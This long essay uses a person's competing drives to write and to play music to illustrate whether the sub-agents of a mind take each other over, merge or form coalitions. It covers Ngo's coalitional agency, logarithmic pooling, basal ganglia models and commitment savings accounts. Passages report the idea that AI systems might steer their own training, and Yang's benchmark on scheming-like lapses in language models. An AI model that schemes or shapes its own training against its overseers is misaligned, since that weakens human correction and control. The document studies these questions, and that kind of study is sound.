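The 2019 claim that nobody can exploit a veto committee still holds. Wentworth was right to withdraw his claim that its members need not be missing out, at least for a committee that considers each change separately, because such a committee can keep each member at 45 hours when each could have 50.

The 2023 essay's conclusion that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility is too strong, since an agent following Petersen's rule avoids them without having a utility function. But sub-agents that hold vetoes and trade without looking ahead can still gain from a contract that makes their preferences more complete, provided they sign it early enough, agree on the odds and can't back out.

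Incomplete preferences may still be easy to lose. An agent that prefers A to B has reason to resist coming to prefer B to A, because it would then choose what it now likes less. Thornley conceded that this reasoning doesn't apply to a gap in preferences. If the person has no preference between a month of writing and a month of music, and a few good concerts lead them to prefer music, they will never choose anything they now consider worse. The person as a whole has no reason to avoid the concerts, although W does.

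## The case that sub-agents stay distinct under a shared decision rule

A contract that ranked every timetable would have to settle thousands of disagreements between W and M in advance. They could instead agree on how to make decisions. The rule "W chooses on weekdays and M chooses at weekends" takes one line to write, and it still works after the person takes up gardening or has a child. Under such a rule, neither sub-agent takes over, and both continue to exist.

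Ngo has developed this idea under the name coalitional agency. He thinks of people, companies and countries as coalitions of smaller agents, which may be coalitions of still smaller ones.

### Goals that bargain over how they change

Ngo started from a puzzle about how goals change. An agent usually has reason to protect its goals, because if it replaces a goal, it stops working towards it. But goals depend on concepts, and concepts change as the agent learns. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven and not hell, and who then discovers that none of these exist. The believer can drop the goal or replace it with a similar one that still makes sense, such as avoiding torture while alive. Keeping it unchanged would mean acting on ever more convoluted guesses about what to do if God existed after all.

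So an agent has some reason to keep its goals as they are and some reason to tidy them up. To work out how the two balance, Ngo makes three assumptions:

1. An agent's goals behave like sub-agents that look after their own interests and understand their situation.
2. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and its other goals bargain with that one over how they will change.
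3. Outside incentives don't dictate what the agent does, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

Ngo calls none of these assumptions obvious. He was writing mainly about AI systems, and one objection to the second assumption is that training changes such a system whether or not its goals agree. He replied that in the long run AI systems may influence their own training, for example by producing the training data. People can already do this, since choosing what to practise gives them some say over what they will later enjoy.

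If the assumptions hold, an agent's goals will depend heavily on where it started. A simple sub-agent can keep a large share of influence because it secured that share before the others became clever. Suppose the person began piano lessons at eight and by eighteen had a piano, a weekly rehearsal and a circle of friends who all play. W develops later and is much better at planning, but M still has its rehearsals. Ngo says his own childhood goals affect his behaviour in this way, and that honouring them usually takes only a small share of his resources, because an adult has far more than the child had.

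This prediction is nearly the opposite of the one in the case for takeover, where a far-sighted W gets the piano sold while M isn't looking ahead. Which prediction is right depends on how hard M's early gains are to undo. W could easily sell a piano, but would take much longer to replace the friends.

### I cut, you choose

In 2025 Ngo described what the shared rule might look like. He had already objected that a merged agent rewards lying, and he wanted a rule under which each sub-agent does best by being honest and following it. He also thought that sub-agents should bargain over the rule rather than outcomes, because a list of agreed outcomes wouldn't cover unforeseen situations.

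The simplest rules he suggests are to put each sub-agent in charge of one kind of decision, draw lots, vote, or let one sub-agent pick which of the others will decide. His best example is the old method for sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses.

Suppose the person has 60 free hours on weekday evenings and 40 at weekends. W needs long stretches, so a weekend hour is worth two evening hours to it, while M values all hours equally. W divides the month's free hours into two piles and M picks one. If W knows nothing about M's tastes, it is safest for W to make the piles equally good for writing. It can put 35 weekend hours in one pile, and the 60 evening hours and remaining 5 weekend hours in the other. Each pile is then worth 70 evening hours to W. M takes the second pile, which has 65 of the 100 hours and so is worth well over half the total to M.

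Neither sub-agent has to believe anything the other says. W values the two piles equally, so it gets half of what the month is worth to it whichever pile M picks, even if M picks badly or out of spite. M gets at least half by its own valuation however W cuts, because it can take the pile it prefers.

Sub-agents can still sometimes gain by being dishonest under this rule. If W knows that M cares only about the number of hours, it can offer 51 evening hours in one pile and everything else in the other. M takes the 51, which is still more than half, and W keeps hours worth 89 to it instead of 70.

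One reader of Ngo's proposal thought that most good self-therapy methods work like "I cut, you choose", because the part of the person running the session can offer things to the other parts but can't force them to accept. This is only an impression, but it applies the procedure directly to parts of a mind.

Two people who divide a cake can eat their slices on the spot, but M's 65 hours arrive over a month, and W could take some of them before M uses them. Cutting and choosing means that W and M needn't trust each other's reports, but they still have to trust each other to keep to the division.

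### Markets, auctions and votes

Sub-agents can disagree about what will happen, what to do and what matters, and Ngo proposes a different mechanism for each.

The usual way to combine predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. A sub-agent can then gain influence by sounding surer than it is. Ngo prefers a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a share pays 1 if the publisher accepts the manuscript, and the current price is 0.5. W believes the chance is 0.8, so it buys, and M believes it is 0.2, so it sells. If W were bluffing and really put the chance at 0.3, it would expect to lose 0.2 on each share it bought. Critch's merged agent also gives more weight to whichever side predicts better, and Ngo takes this as a sign that sub-agents who bargained over rules would tend to arrive at something like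 a market.

Markets are less suited to choosing actions. A trader who expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit from betting on any part of it, but a sub-agent that wants the plan to succeed needs every part to happen. For example, a writing weekend requires a train ticket, a room and a cancelled rehearsal, and any two of these are useless without the third. One sub-agent therefore has to control the whole plan for a while.

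Ngo suspects that sub-agents should bid for that control. Say W expects a Saturday in the library to earn a reward of 6, and M expects a rehearsal to earn 8. If the plan with the highest claimed value wins, W can claim 10 and get the Saturday without paying anything. In an auction, W would have to pay its bid of 10 from its own budget for a reward of only 6, so it does better to bid no more than 6 and let M have the day. A reader pointed out that a bidder might still overpay now to mislead its rivals and profit later.

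An auction needs a shared measure of how well a plan turned out. Neither markets nor experience can provide one, because no future event will show whether writing matters more than music. Ngo would put that question to a vote. He favours the random ballot, which Newberry and Ord had proposed for an imagined parliament of moral views. Each voter names its favourite option, and one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter gets the option it named, so it has no reason to name anything but its favourite.

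Random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose W values a month of writing at 1, songwriting at 0.8 and music at 0, while M values music at 1, songwriting at 0.8 and writing at 0. If each votes for its favorite and has an equal chance of being drawn, each expects 0.5. If both vote for songwriting, each gets 0.8 for certain. Ngo expects pairs of sub-agents to make deals like this, then pairs of pairs, until there is a hierarchy of coalitions. He admits the drawback that each sub-agent has reason to start from an extreme position to win more concessions.

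A decision rule isn't obviously an agent, because an expected utility maximiser has beliefs and goals of its own, while a voting procedure only turns other agents' wishes into decisions. Ngo answers that the prices in the market can count as the whole agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. He conjectures that idealised sub-agents bargaining over rules would often settle on roughly this kind of system, but he describes the work as vague and tentative and has offered no proof.

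### When a coin toss is better than either result

Under random ballots, W and M face a lottery. An expected utility maximiser may accept a lottery but never prefers it to every one of its possible results. Scott Garrabrant, whose work Ngo draws on, thinks a rational agent should sometimes have that preference.

In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant argues against the independence axiom, which is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's (VNM) four axioms of expected utility and one of the assumptions behind Harsanyi's theorem. Under this axiom, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others never changes which of the two an agent prefers. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial, but a committee with vetoes violates one of them, completeness.

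In Garrabrant's alternative, an agent has several weighted utility functions. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under each function, then combines the results with a weighted geometric average. For two functions with equal weights, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities.

The person's one spare room can hold a desk or a piano. The desk is worth 1 to W and 0 to M, and the piano is worth 0 to W and 1 to M, so each scores √(1 × 0) = 0. A fair toss between them gives each sub-agent an expected 0.5, so it scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. This breaks the axiom. Since the desk and the piano score the same, mixing a 0.5 chance of the desk into each should leave the scores equal. But the desk mixed with itself is a certain desk, which scores 0, and the piano mixed with the desk is a fair toss, which scores 0.5.

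If the desk wins the toss and the agent then looks at the room afresh, the desk scores 0 and another toss scores 0.5, so the agent would keep tossing for ever. To avoid this, it has to count the original toss as having settled the matter fairly. Ngo summarises Garrabrant as arguing that the axiom is unjustified because rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through an earlier agreement, or even through one they would have made if asked.

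Supporters of merger can reply that W and M could toss first and then build an expected utility maximiser that cares only about the winner. But the two designs behave differently if a second room unexpectedly becomes free. If W won the toss, the maximiser will put another desk in the room, while Garrabrant's agent will give it to the piano, because any arrangement that leaves M with nothing scores 0. This sort of case makes Ngo worry about merging, since sub-agents would like some protection for their interests in situations they didn't foresee.

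A reader of Garrabrant's essay questioned whether chances are the right thing to equalize. If the room goes to the desk, the person could spend more on M in other ways until the two have done about equally well. The reader suspected that this would make the independence axiom hold again, but wasn't sure the calculation could be made to work when some sub-agents are harder to satisfy than others.

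### Pooling, and when every member gains

A coalition is more likely to last if every member is better off inside it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) asked when that is possible. They describe an agent by the probability it gives to each outcome, on the view that an agent predicts what it intends to bring about. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. Training usually rewards neural networks, the paper's subject, for the logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer.

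To combine several agents, they use logarithmic pooling. If agent i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ, with weights that add up to 1, the group's probability is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own. One outcome with probability 0 from any member gets 0 from the group, so each member has a veto over what it absolutely rules out.

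Lee and colleagues' method for forming a group where everybody gains works for W and M if both like songwriting best. The table shows the probabilities for a free evening, with equal weights. The last column is a simple average of the two sub-agents' probabilities.

| Outcome | W | M | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriting | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Prose | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
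| Piano practice | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

The pool multiplies the two probabilities for each option and takes the square root. Songwriting gets √(0.899 × 0.899) = 0.899, and each of the others gets √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01. Dividing each result by their total, 0.919, gives the column in the table.

On its own, W has an expected utility of

0.899 ln 0.899 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.001 ln 0.001 ≈ −0.33.

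Under the pool, it expects

0.978 ln 0.899 + 0.011 ln 0.1 + 0.011 ln 0.001 ≈ −0.20.

W therefore gains about 0.13, and by symmetry so does M. Under the simple average, each would expect about −0.56 and lose. The paper proves that a simple average can never leave one member better off without making another worse off. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, and a member that hates the others' choices can lose heavily when another member is chosen.

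That is uncomfortably close to the random ballot that Ngo recommended for values. But the theorem counts against averaging W's and M's full sets of probabilities, whereas voters in a random ballot name only their favourites, and W and M would both name songwriting.

With only two outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can't both gain from logarithmic pooling either. Suppose the choice is between writing and music, and W gives writing 0.9 while M gives it 0.6. Both favour writing, and the pool gives it about 0.79, so M gains and W loses. If M gives writing 0.2 instead, the pool gives it 0.6, and both lose because each agent's favoured outcome becomes less likely. Adding a third outcome can let both gain, because it can be something both already favour.

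More outcomes don't help if each member strongly favours a different one. Suppose the choice is between writing, music and running, and W, M and R each give their own activity a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05. W gains only if the group gives writing more than 0.9, and M gains only if it gives music more than 0.9. The group can't do both, so no choice of weights makes all three members better off. Lee and colleagues prove that groups like this exist for any number of members.

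These results support coalitions less than they might seem to. In the songwriting example, W gains from a coalition with M because, on its own, it would spend one evening in ten on prose, which it likes much less than songwriting. W could gain even more without M by writing songs every evening. The results compare the coalition with what W tends to do alone, not with the best W could do. Also, the sub-agents that most need a coalition are the ones whose favourites clash.

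The pool also accepts whatever probabilities its members report. If W gives writing a probability of 0.9 and M gives it 0.1, an equally weighted pool gives it 0.5. W could raise that to about 0.77 by falsely reporting 0.99. Logarithmic pooling would therefore need a separate mechanism to keep its members honest.

Ngo hopes for a theory that applies equally to a country, a person and a part of a person, and the paper's results give that hope mixed support. If W is a pool of smaller sub-agents, replacing W with its parts leaves the group's probabilities unchanged. But W can gain from joining while one of its parts loses. For example, W might combine a wish to write songs with a wish to finish a novel, and the deal with M might serve only the wish to write songs.

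### Promises, waste and leaders

M also risks W breaking the songwriting deal. If W secretly votes for writing while M keeps its word, the month is equally likely to go to writing or songwriting. W's expected value is then 0.9, compared with 0.8 for keeping the deal, and M's is 0.4. The random ballot stops W from gaining by misstating its favourite, but it gives W no reason to keep a promise to vote for something else.

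If they vote every month, M can retaliate. Suppose that after one betrayal both go back to voting for their favourites. W gains 0.1 once and then loses 0.3 every month, so it does better to keep the deal if it cares about the following months. A sub-agent that cared only about the current month would break the deal, and so would one that could use its extra month to disable the other permanently.

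Ngo raises a harder version of this problem about one agent at different times. A later self may find that an earlier self made a burdensome promise out of ignorance. The earlier self is gone and can't retaliate, and it was too unsophisticated to predict whether its successor would keep the promise. Ngo replies that the later self also has successors. If it ignores its past selves' promises, it has no reason to expect its successors to keep its own, so many agents might settle on keeping their past selves' promises. He calls this "not implausible" and treats it as something still to work out. As it stands, the argument depends on the later self believing that its own choice indicates what its successors will do.

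One reader expected such coalitions to collapse, because the sub-agents could pick a leader by lot and let it run everything. Ngo answered that this would be far from the Pareto frontier. That is true for W and M, since a random leader gives each an expected 0.5, while songwriting gives each 0.8. He granted that countries often fall into dictatorship, but thought that other countries tend to overtake the ones that do. His answer works against a leader that cares only for itself, but not against a merged agent with equal weights, because that agent would choose songwriting too.

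Divided control also wastes time, as the coalition's equal halves did during the building work. Ngo accepts such losses to avoid giving one party all the power.

Ngo is more concerned about what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which an organisation's parts become so entangled that it works less and less well. A coalition is prone to this because many sub-agents weigh in on every decision. Ngo suggests drawing clear boundaries around what each sub-agent controls, or reorganising them from time to time, though they may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above. A commenter drawing on introspection suspected that boundaries also cause trouble, because sub-agents compete to get around them, and that letting every sub-agent weigh in might help them find compromises.

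Ngo cites the United States as evidence that coalitions can last. It began as a coalition of states and has since balanced their rights against the benefits of central power. Another reader added the Persian and Roman empires, which tolerated local religions and customs, at least for peoples who surrendered. But states have courts, armies and written constitutions, which a mind lacks. A different reader doubted that the same theory should apply at every scale, because the parts of one animal live or die together while the members of a community can prosper separately. That difference should make cooperation easier inside a person than between people, which strengthens the case for inner coalitions but weakens the analogy with states.

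### Whether one agent could simply listen

An agent may not need sub-agents to get these benefits. A commenter on Ngo's proposal argued that a single agent could choose to listen to others and commit to doing whatever their coalition would endorse, before knowing what that was. On this view, the useful part of coalitional agency is a skill that an individual could have.

Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the idea of a company because individuals could sign separate contracts with each other. Talking about the company makes it easier to see things like a fight over its personnel policy. The commenter replied that one still wouldn't want to define individuals as companies.

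Much of this disagreement is about description, but the difference has practical consequences for M. If W runs the person's life and has chosen to listen to M, M's influence lasts only while W keeps listening. If M controls the weekends, W has to take them away to end that influence. The two arrangements could produce the same timetable for years and still differ in what happens when W changes its mind.

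### The cosmopolitan Leviathan

Some people go further and expect strong minds to keep admitting new sub-agents. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticises this idea in *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* and tentatively names Ngo as one of the people who seem to hold a version of it. In the title, a Leviathan is a coalition that agrees on a contract and enforces it, and a cosmopolitan one takes in an ever wider range of members. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise.

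The argument starts from the fact that almost any goal is easier to reach with more understanding. Suppose a sub-agent, W, wants to write a novel about a pianist, which requires understanding music. If that understanding brings a love of music for its own sake, the mind gains a new sub-agent, M. The older sub-agents are together stronger than M, so they can offer it terms. M will share its understanding and can use theirs, it will join them in offering the same terms to later sub-agents, and they will destroy it if it tries to take over. M accepts and joins the coalition.

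The argument's unstated premise is that new understanding comes with new goals. Benson-Tilsen also objects to treating goals as little people. For the argument to work, a goal would need to be able to threaten the whole mind, keep track of agreements and respond to threats. It would also have to be separate enough from the other goals to lose influence to them, which is doubtful if they share the same mental work.

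That leads to a dilemma about what M is. If M is a real agent that worked out how to understand music, then W could presumably work it out too. W could then have the person take lessons purely for the sake of the novel, without giving M a share of the evenings. If M isn't much like an agent, it can't negotiate, so whatever happens to the mind's goals won't be the result of trade. Benson-Tilsen allows that M could be something in between, but asks what that would be and whether any form of the argument would work for it.

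A mind's goals may still change as it learns. Benson-Tilsen suspects that much of this change is the mind working out what it meant all along. On that reading, the medieval believer who gives up on heaven and tries to avoid torture is clarifying one aim rather than compromising between several.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that the argument seems to work for human societies and explains this by the fixed size of the human skull. No single person can keep growing cleverer, so strong new ideas come mainly from new people, and nobody can silence them all without losing those ideas. W and M, however, share one skull. W can use the same memory, hands and musical training as M, so it has little need to trade with M for understanding. M can offer W an end to the broken evenings, but that gives W a reason to share power only while M can still disrupt its plans.

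## First dispute: whether the parts can plan against each other

The arguments for takeover, merger and coalition all depend on W and M looking ahead and expecting each other to do the same. If the drives to write and to play music are just habits or cravings, they can't foresee anything, and all three arguments have to change.

### One planner that serves one goal at a time

Some critics believe that a brain has only one planner, which serves different goals in turn. One critic describes having a stack of things to do, with one goal directing the person at a time while a few other goals check that it doesn't harm them too much.

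Another critic, who worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for about twenty years, argues that there would be only one planner. Planning several steps takes many of the brain's higher areas, connected through what neuroscientists call the global workspace. This network shares one piece of information at a time with many brain systems, and its contents are roughly what the person is conscious of. While W is using it to arrange a weekend at the library, M can't use it to arrange a rehearsal.

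M can still pull against W while W plans, but only through fairly simple associations. The neuroscientist gives the example of someone writing a comment for an online forum who has learned that forceful comments bring unpleasant replies and that insightful ones feel good. As they imagine different wordings, the reward they expect goes up and down, so at one moment they want to close the website and at the next they can't stop polishing a sentence. Each pull is only a response to an expected reward, though it may feel like two parts scheming against each other.

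But while a goal controls a person's planning, the whole person can scheme on its behalf. Schelling's smoker schemes against a later self by carrying no cigarettes. People easily forget the tricks they play on themselves, so the results can look like the work of a hidden enemy. Some tricks need hardly any planning. One person trying to save money felt tempted to buy a pizza quickly, before they could notice the price.

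The neuroscientist concedes that all the evidence for a single planner is indirect. Even if there is only one planner and the parts take turns using it, they can still harm each other. W needs the planner for only an afternoon to sell the piano before M's turn comes.

### Processes that a mind starts for itself

Some parts can't plan against each other because another process controls them. Suppose a person wants caffeine and starts a process whose only aim is to get coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the person decides to have tea. If the coffee process were an independent agent, it would try to make the person walk to a café instead.

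The writer who gives this example thinks such clashes did enough harm that brains developed general ways of managing the processes they start. A managed process works within a limited field, can't consider certain options, and can be stopped by its parent process. An unmanaged one has none of these limits. Many degrees of management are possible, but the writer thinks most processes are near one end or the other.

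A parent that keeps a process away from a few harmful ideas also blocks many useful ones, and the writer has observed that closely managed processes seem weaker. A parent can avoid this problem by choosing a process that already prefers to cooperate. The writer reports no experiments, and one reader found the idea neurologically implausible.

### A robot with one weak planner

Kaj Sotala describes people as collections of sub-agents in a series of essays. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), Sotala designs an imaginary robot to show how such parts could develop through ordinary learning. Internal Family Systems is a school of psychotherapy according to which some parts of the mind protect the person from painful memories held by other parts.

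The robot learns by trial and error, which is dangerous when an error could destroy it. It therefore has several specialised parts:

- A fear model remembers what came before past disasters, such as burning a finger on a stove, and raises an alarm in similar situations.
- A manager learns which actions tend to set off the alarm and blocks them in advance.
- A firefighter tries to silence the alarm once it has started.
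- A planner looks for the action with the greatest reward, but it has few votes.

The parts send fears, thoughts and intentions to a workspace that holds one item at a time. At each step the robot picks an item at random, with odds that depend on how many votes each item has. An intention leads to action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps.

This makes blocking an action much easier than carrying one out. Suppose a person worked this way and had a manager that avoided writing, perhaps because a teacher once ridiculed their stories. Writing has 80% of the votes but must hold the workspace for ten steps in a row. Its chance of doing so in any given ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The manager can usually interrupt it with the other 20%, using any distraction.

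The parts in Sotala's model can't see each other, but they can still form alliances. Suppose a curious part wants to poke the stove, while the planner wants to cook dinner. A manager that guards against burns may learn that voting for dinner reduces the poking. The manager then supports the planner without knowing that the planner exists.

A manager can also stay hidden. If it votes for whatever distracts the robot from a dangerous subject, the only sign of it is that the robot keeps forgetting things. Another part, which builds the robot's story about itself, sees only the robot's actions and the intentions before them, so it may conclude that the robot is forgetful.

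So the robot has alliances and concealment, but the other parts can easily outvote the only one that plans. That is close to the critics' view, which also centres on a single workspace. One reader objected that the same behaviour could be explained without parts, and that dividing a person into little people explains nothing. The reply was that these parts are much simpler than people and only learn from their successes and failures, but parts that simple can't make contracts or work out what a rival will do next month.

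Sotala calls the robot a deliberate simplification and notes that there is little peer-reviewed evidence for the therapy. Much of the support comes from personal experience. One reader of *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* described a crippling fear and shame that suddenly lifted in 2018, after which the reader almost completely stopped wanting to watch television, read manga or play video games. This is what one would expect if firefighters no longer had painful feelings to suppress, but also if people simply distract themselves when they feel bad.

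### Defences that adapt

Ngo gives examples in which the parts seem more cunning. Someone discovers that they get more work done if they write a schedule. After a while, the part that is afraid of work usually "figures out the trick" and makes writing the schedule unpleasant too. In another example, a person's career-driven parts threaten to ruin a holiday with thoughts of work, so that the stressed parts won't ask for one. Parts also hide information from each other, as when people convince themselves that their motives are more altruistic than they are.

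The delay in the first example suggests learning rather than planning. If schedules always lead to unpleasant afternoons, they will start to seem unpleasant too. Sotala describes the Little Albert experiment, in which a researcher made a frightening noise whenever a baby saw a rat. The baby soon feared the rat and then furry things in general. Similarly, someone who has worried about work through three holidays may stop wanting a fourth, whether or not any part of them intended that.

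One participant in the debate thought self-deception counted heavily against the critics, because people often seek status without quite knowing they are doing it. The neuroscientist replied that self-deception can work well without complex reasoning, because turning away from a painful thought takes only one step and the relief reinforces it.

Ngo's account of reasoning is also closer to the critics' view than these examples suggest. He compares the parts to several emotional monkeys that pull an "intellectual argument lever" whenever it might help them against the others. If they share one lever, they presumably have to take turns using it.

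The remaining disagreement is about how much a part can do while another is in control. One participant suspected that the critics were underestimating how much purposeful activity goes on in the background, and gave the example of struggling over whether to go to bed. Tiredness pulls the person towards sleep, as does the need for tomorrow to go well, but a third pull is against sleep because it will bring tomorrow sooner. The critics accept that such pulls can act at the same time, but the example doesn't show that any of the pulls has a plan.

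### How a brain picks one action

We know more from brain research about how options compete than about whether they plan. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, consider a simplified animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. It needs a way to choose the option with the most support, switch quickly when another overtakes it, and keep the others from interfering. It should also favour whatever it is already doing, or it may dither like Minsky's hungry and thirsty animal.

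In Minsky's cross-exclusion, every option suppresses every other, which takes n(n − 1) connections for n options. A central switch needs only 2n, because each option has one connection to the switch and one back. Ten options would need 90 connections without a switch and 20 with one. Adding an eleventh would take 20 more without a switch and 2 more with one. Redgrave and colleagues argued that evolution should usually favor the design with fewer connections. They proposed that the switch is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brains of all vertebrates.

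In *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, Humphries and Gurney explain how a computer model of the switch works. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly, about 60 times a second in primates, and inhibit the cells they connect to. The switch selects an action by lifting this inhibition. Each option sends a focused signal that quiets its own output cells, while a more general signal excites the output cells of every option. Only the option with the most support quiets its output cells enough to be selected. A feedback loop weakens the general signal as the number of options grows, so adding options doesn't prevent the switch from selecting one.

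In *The Robot Basal Ganglia* (2002), Prescott, Gurney and colleagues tested the idea by giving a robot a version of the model. Humphries and Gurney report that robots using the model moved smoothly from one action to the next as support for each action changed, though the tests also exposed gaps in the theory.

Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, based their model on an earlier one that matched the anatomy of a monkey's basal ganglia and the resting activity of their cells. They then found that the new model could select actions. They noted that researchers still disagree about how the different structures contribute. But Coizet and Ambroggi (2024), in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, describe the role of the basal ganglia in selection as widely accepted.

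A switch of this kind needs only one number for each option, on a common scale. W doesn't need any information about M, let alone a plan to outwit it. Options can therefore compete strongly without any planning.

But the switch doesn't rule out planning either, since an option's support could come from a craving or from an elaborate strategy. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* lists "only one program" at a time among the requirements for a good selector. This limits what the body does, but each part could still plan for a different action.

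The critics' argument requires a similar limit on thinking. Redgrave and colleagues proposed that the basal ganglia also settle conflicts over limited cognitive resources, so goals would compete for the capacity to plan. But a robot that chooses well between actions is poor evidence that a brain can work on only one plan at a time.

### When rewards pick the winner

Even if the parts don't plan, W or M can grow stronger because of what happens after the person acts on it. Suppose each starts with a strength of 4, and the person chooses between writing and music each evening with odds in proportion to their strengths. Each rehearsal ends in applause, which adds 1 to M's strength. Evenings of writing end in silence and add nothing to W's. After six rehearsals M has a strength of 10, so the applause alone has raised the chance of music the next evening from 50% to 71%.

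Rewards depend on what a person does, so they can strengthen a motive that nobody meant to encourage. A wish to write and a wish to be admired as a writer both lead a person to write, and praise for the writing strengthens both. The difference might appear only years later, when someone offers the person an interesting job as an anonymous ghostwriter.

Scott Alexander applies this kind of explanation to willpower in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. He suggests that the "I" who tries to resist a bag of Doritos is a planning module that competes with older instincts. Which of them wins depends partly on fixed rules and partly on how much each has been reinforced in the past.

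Alexander conjectures that AI systems could develop the same weakness. Training might first give a system something like reflexes, then a planner on top of them. The planner would at first be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to rely mainly on the reflexes. With enough training, the system should rely more on the planner, but the reflexes might still override it in some situations. Alexander says this fits his best guess about willpower, but he doesn't know how true it is.

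His conjecture weakens the argument that long-term motives will beat myopic ones. A long-term motive may work out exactly how to defeat a craving and still lose, because it hasn't yet earned enough influence to carry out the plan.

### Weakness of will in language models

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, looked for weakness of will in language models. Yang asked 11 models whether scheming was the best course of action, all things considered, and all answered no. Yet OpenAI and Apollo Research had found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of advanced models. Yang suggests that such behaviour may come from many small lapses rather than a stable hidden goal.

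To measure small lapses, Yang used 132 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Each model answered each question in its original wording, reworded, after a passage of unrelated text, and under what Yang calls temptation. A temptation might be a claim that many people give a different answer, a misleading multiple-choice option, or a question like "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly the first time.

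| Model | Still correct when reworded | Still correct after unrelated text | Still correct under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |

The ranges cover four ways of generating the answers. In further tests, larger models were better at resisting claims about what many people think, but size had a mixed effect on how well models resisted the other temptations.

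Yang calls the benchmark preliminary and too easy, and it also shows little about sub-agents. A model that changes its answer when told that many people disagree may be treating their opinion as evidence, which doesn't require any part of it to want the wrong answer. The scheming question tests what a model will endorse in general, which may differ from what it is inclined to do in a particular case, so the contrast doesn't show that two parts are competing for control.

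### What habits and drives can still do

Even if W and M are only drives, a version of the argument for attacking early still holds. It requires only that the attacker can look ahead, and the person's planner can do that for W. On a quiet Sunday when the wish to write is strong, the person might realise that the band's weekly booking will soon take over their evenings, and sell the piano. But this happens only if W guides what the person does at some point before the booking starts. M's pull may also make the thought of selling the piano too unpleasant to pursue.

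The standoff between M, W and R depends much more on foresight, since a drive can't turn down an ally for fear of what that ally will do next. But drives could still learn to leave each other alone. If every attempt to cut rehearsals has led to a miserable week with little writing, the person may stop trying. Learning this takes several failed attacks, so it gives little protection against an attack that succeeds permanently the first time.

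Learning might produce something similar to a merger, even though nobody can negotiate one on behalf of two drives. The brain's switch already compares W and M on one scale, and experience could adjust their strengths until the person wastes few evenings. Wentworth and Lorell allowed for this when they suggested that evolution or a designer might set an agent's preferences in advance. The result would still differ from a merged agent with fixed weights, because hunger, tiredness or a recent concert can change a drive's strength within hours.

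A coalition's rule can also survive as a habit. The person may write on weekdays and play at weekends for years without W and M agreeing to anything. Ngo's concern about honesty still applies, even though a drive can't decide to lie. If M gets an extra evening only when the longing for music becomes unbearable, the extra evenings reinforce that longing, and the person may feel it more often.

### What would settle the question

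A reader of Sotala's essays suggested studying people with dissociative identity disorder, whose sub-agents seem easy to see and seem to communicate badly. Their sub-agents might sabotage each other and struggle for control. But if the identities take turns, they could all be using the same planner, so researchers would need evidence that two of them were planning at the same time.

To show that one part plans against another, an experiment would have to rule out both learning and deliberate thought by the whole person. A defence that appears only after several bad experiences could be a learned habit, and even one that works the first time could be a plan made by the whole person rather than by a part.

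Suppose somebody who keeps putting off their writing starts a memory task that takes up all their attention. A researcher waits until the task has begun to show them a new device that will lock the piano that evening unless they complete an unfamiliar series of steps. If people repeatedly completed the steps while doing the memory task as well as ever, and couldn't report having thought about the piano, that would be strong evidence that a part can plan on its own. If they managed it only when they did worse on the memory task, or only after the device had kept them from playing for several evenings, the critics' explanation would be enough.

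## Second dispute: whether suppressing a rival works and is worth the cost

Even if a person's motives can't plan, the whole person can plan in favor of one of them. But the case for takeover also depends on the losing motive staying suppressed, and on suppression being less of a burden than living with that motive. Economists have tested this by offering people ways to restrict their own future choices. Biologists have studied a similar contest among the genes of one animal, and one mathematical study raises doubts about whether a brain would gain anything by ending its conflicts.

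### Savings that the saver can't touch

In 2003 a rural bank in the Philippines began offering some of its customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) used the account to test whether people want to be held to their plans and whether this helps them.

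The researchers assigned customers at random to three groups and surveyed 1,777 of them. A marketer visited the first group, talked about saving and offered the locked account. The second group got the same visit without the offer, and the third got no visit. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) accepted. Almost half of those who accepted were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday.

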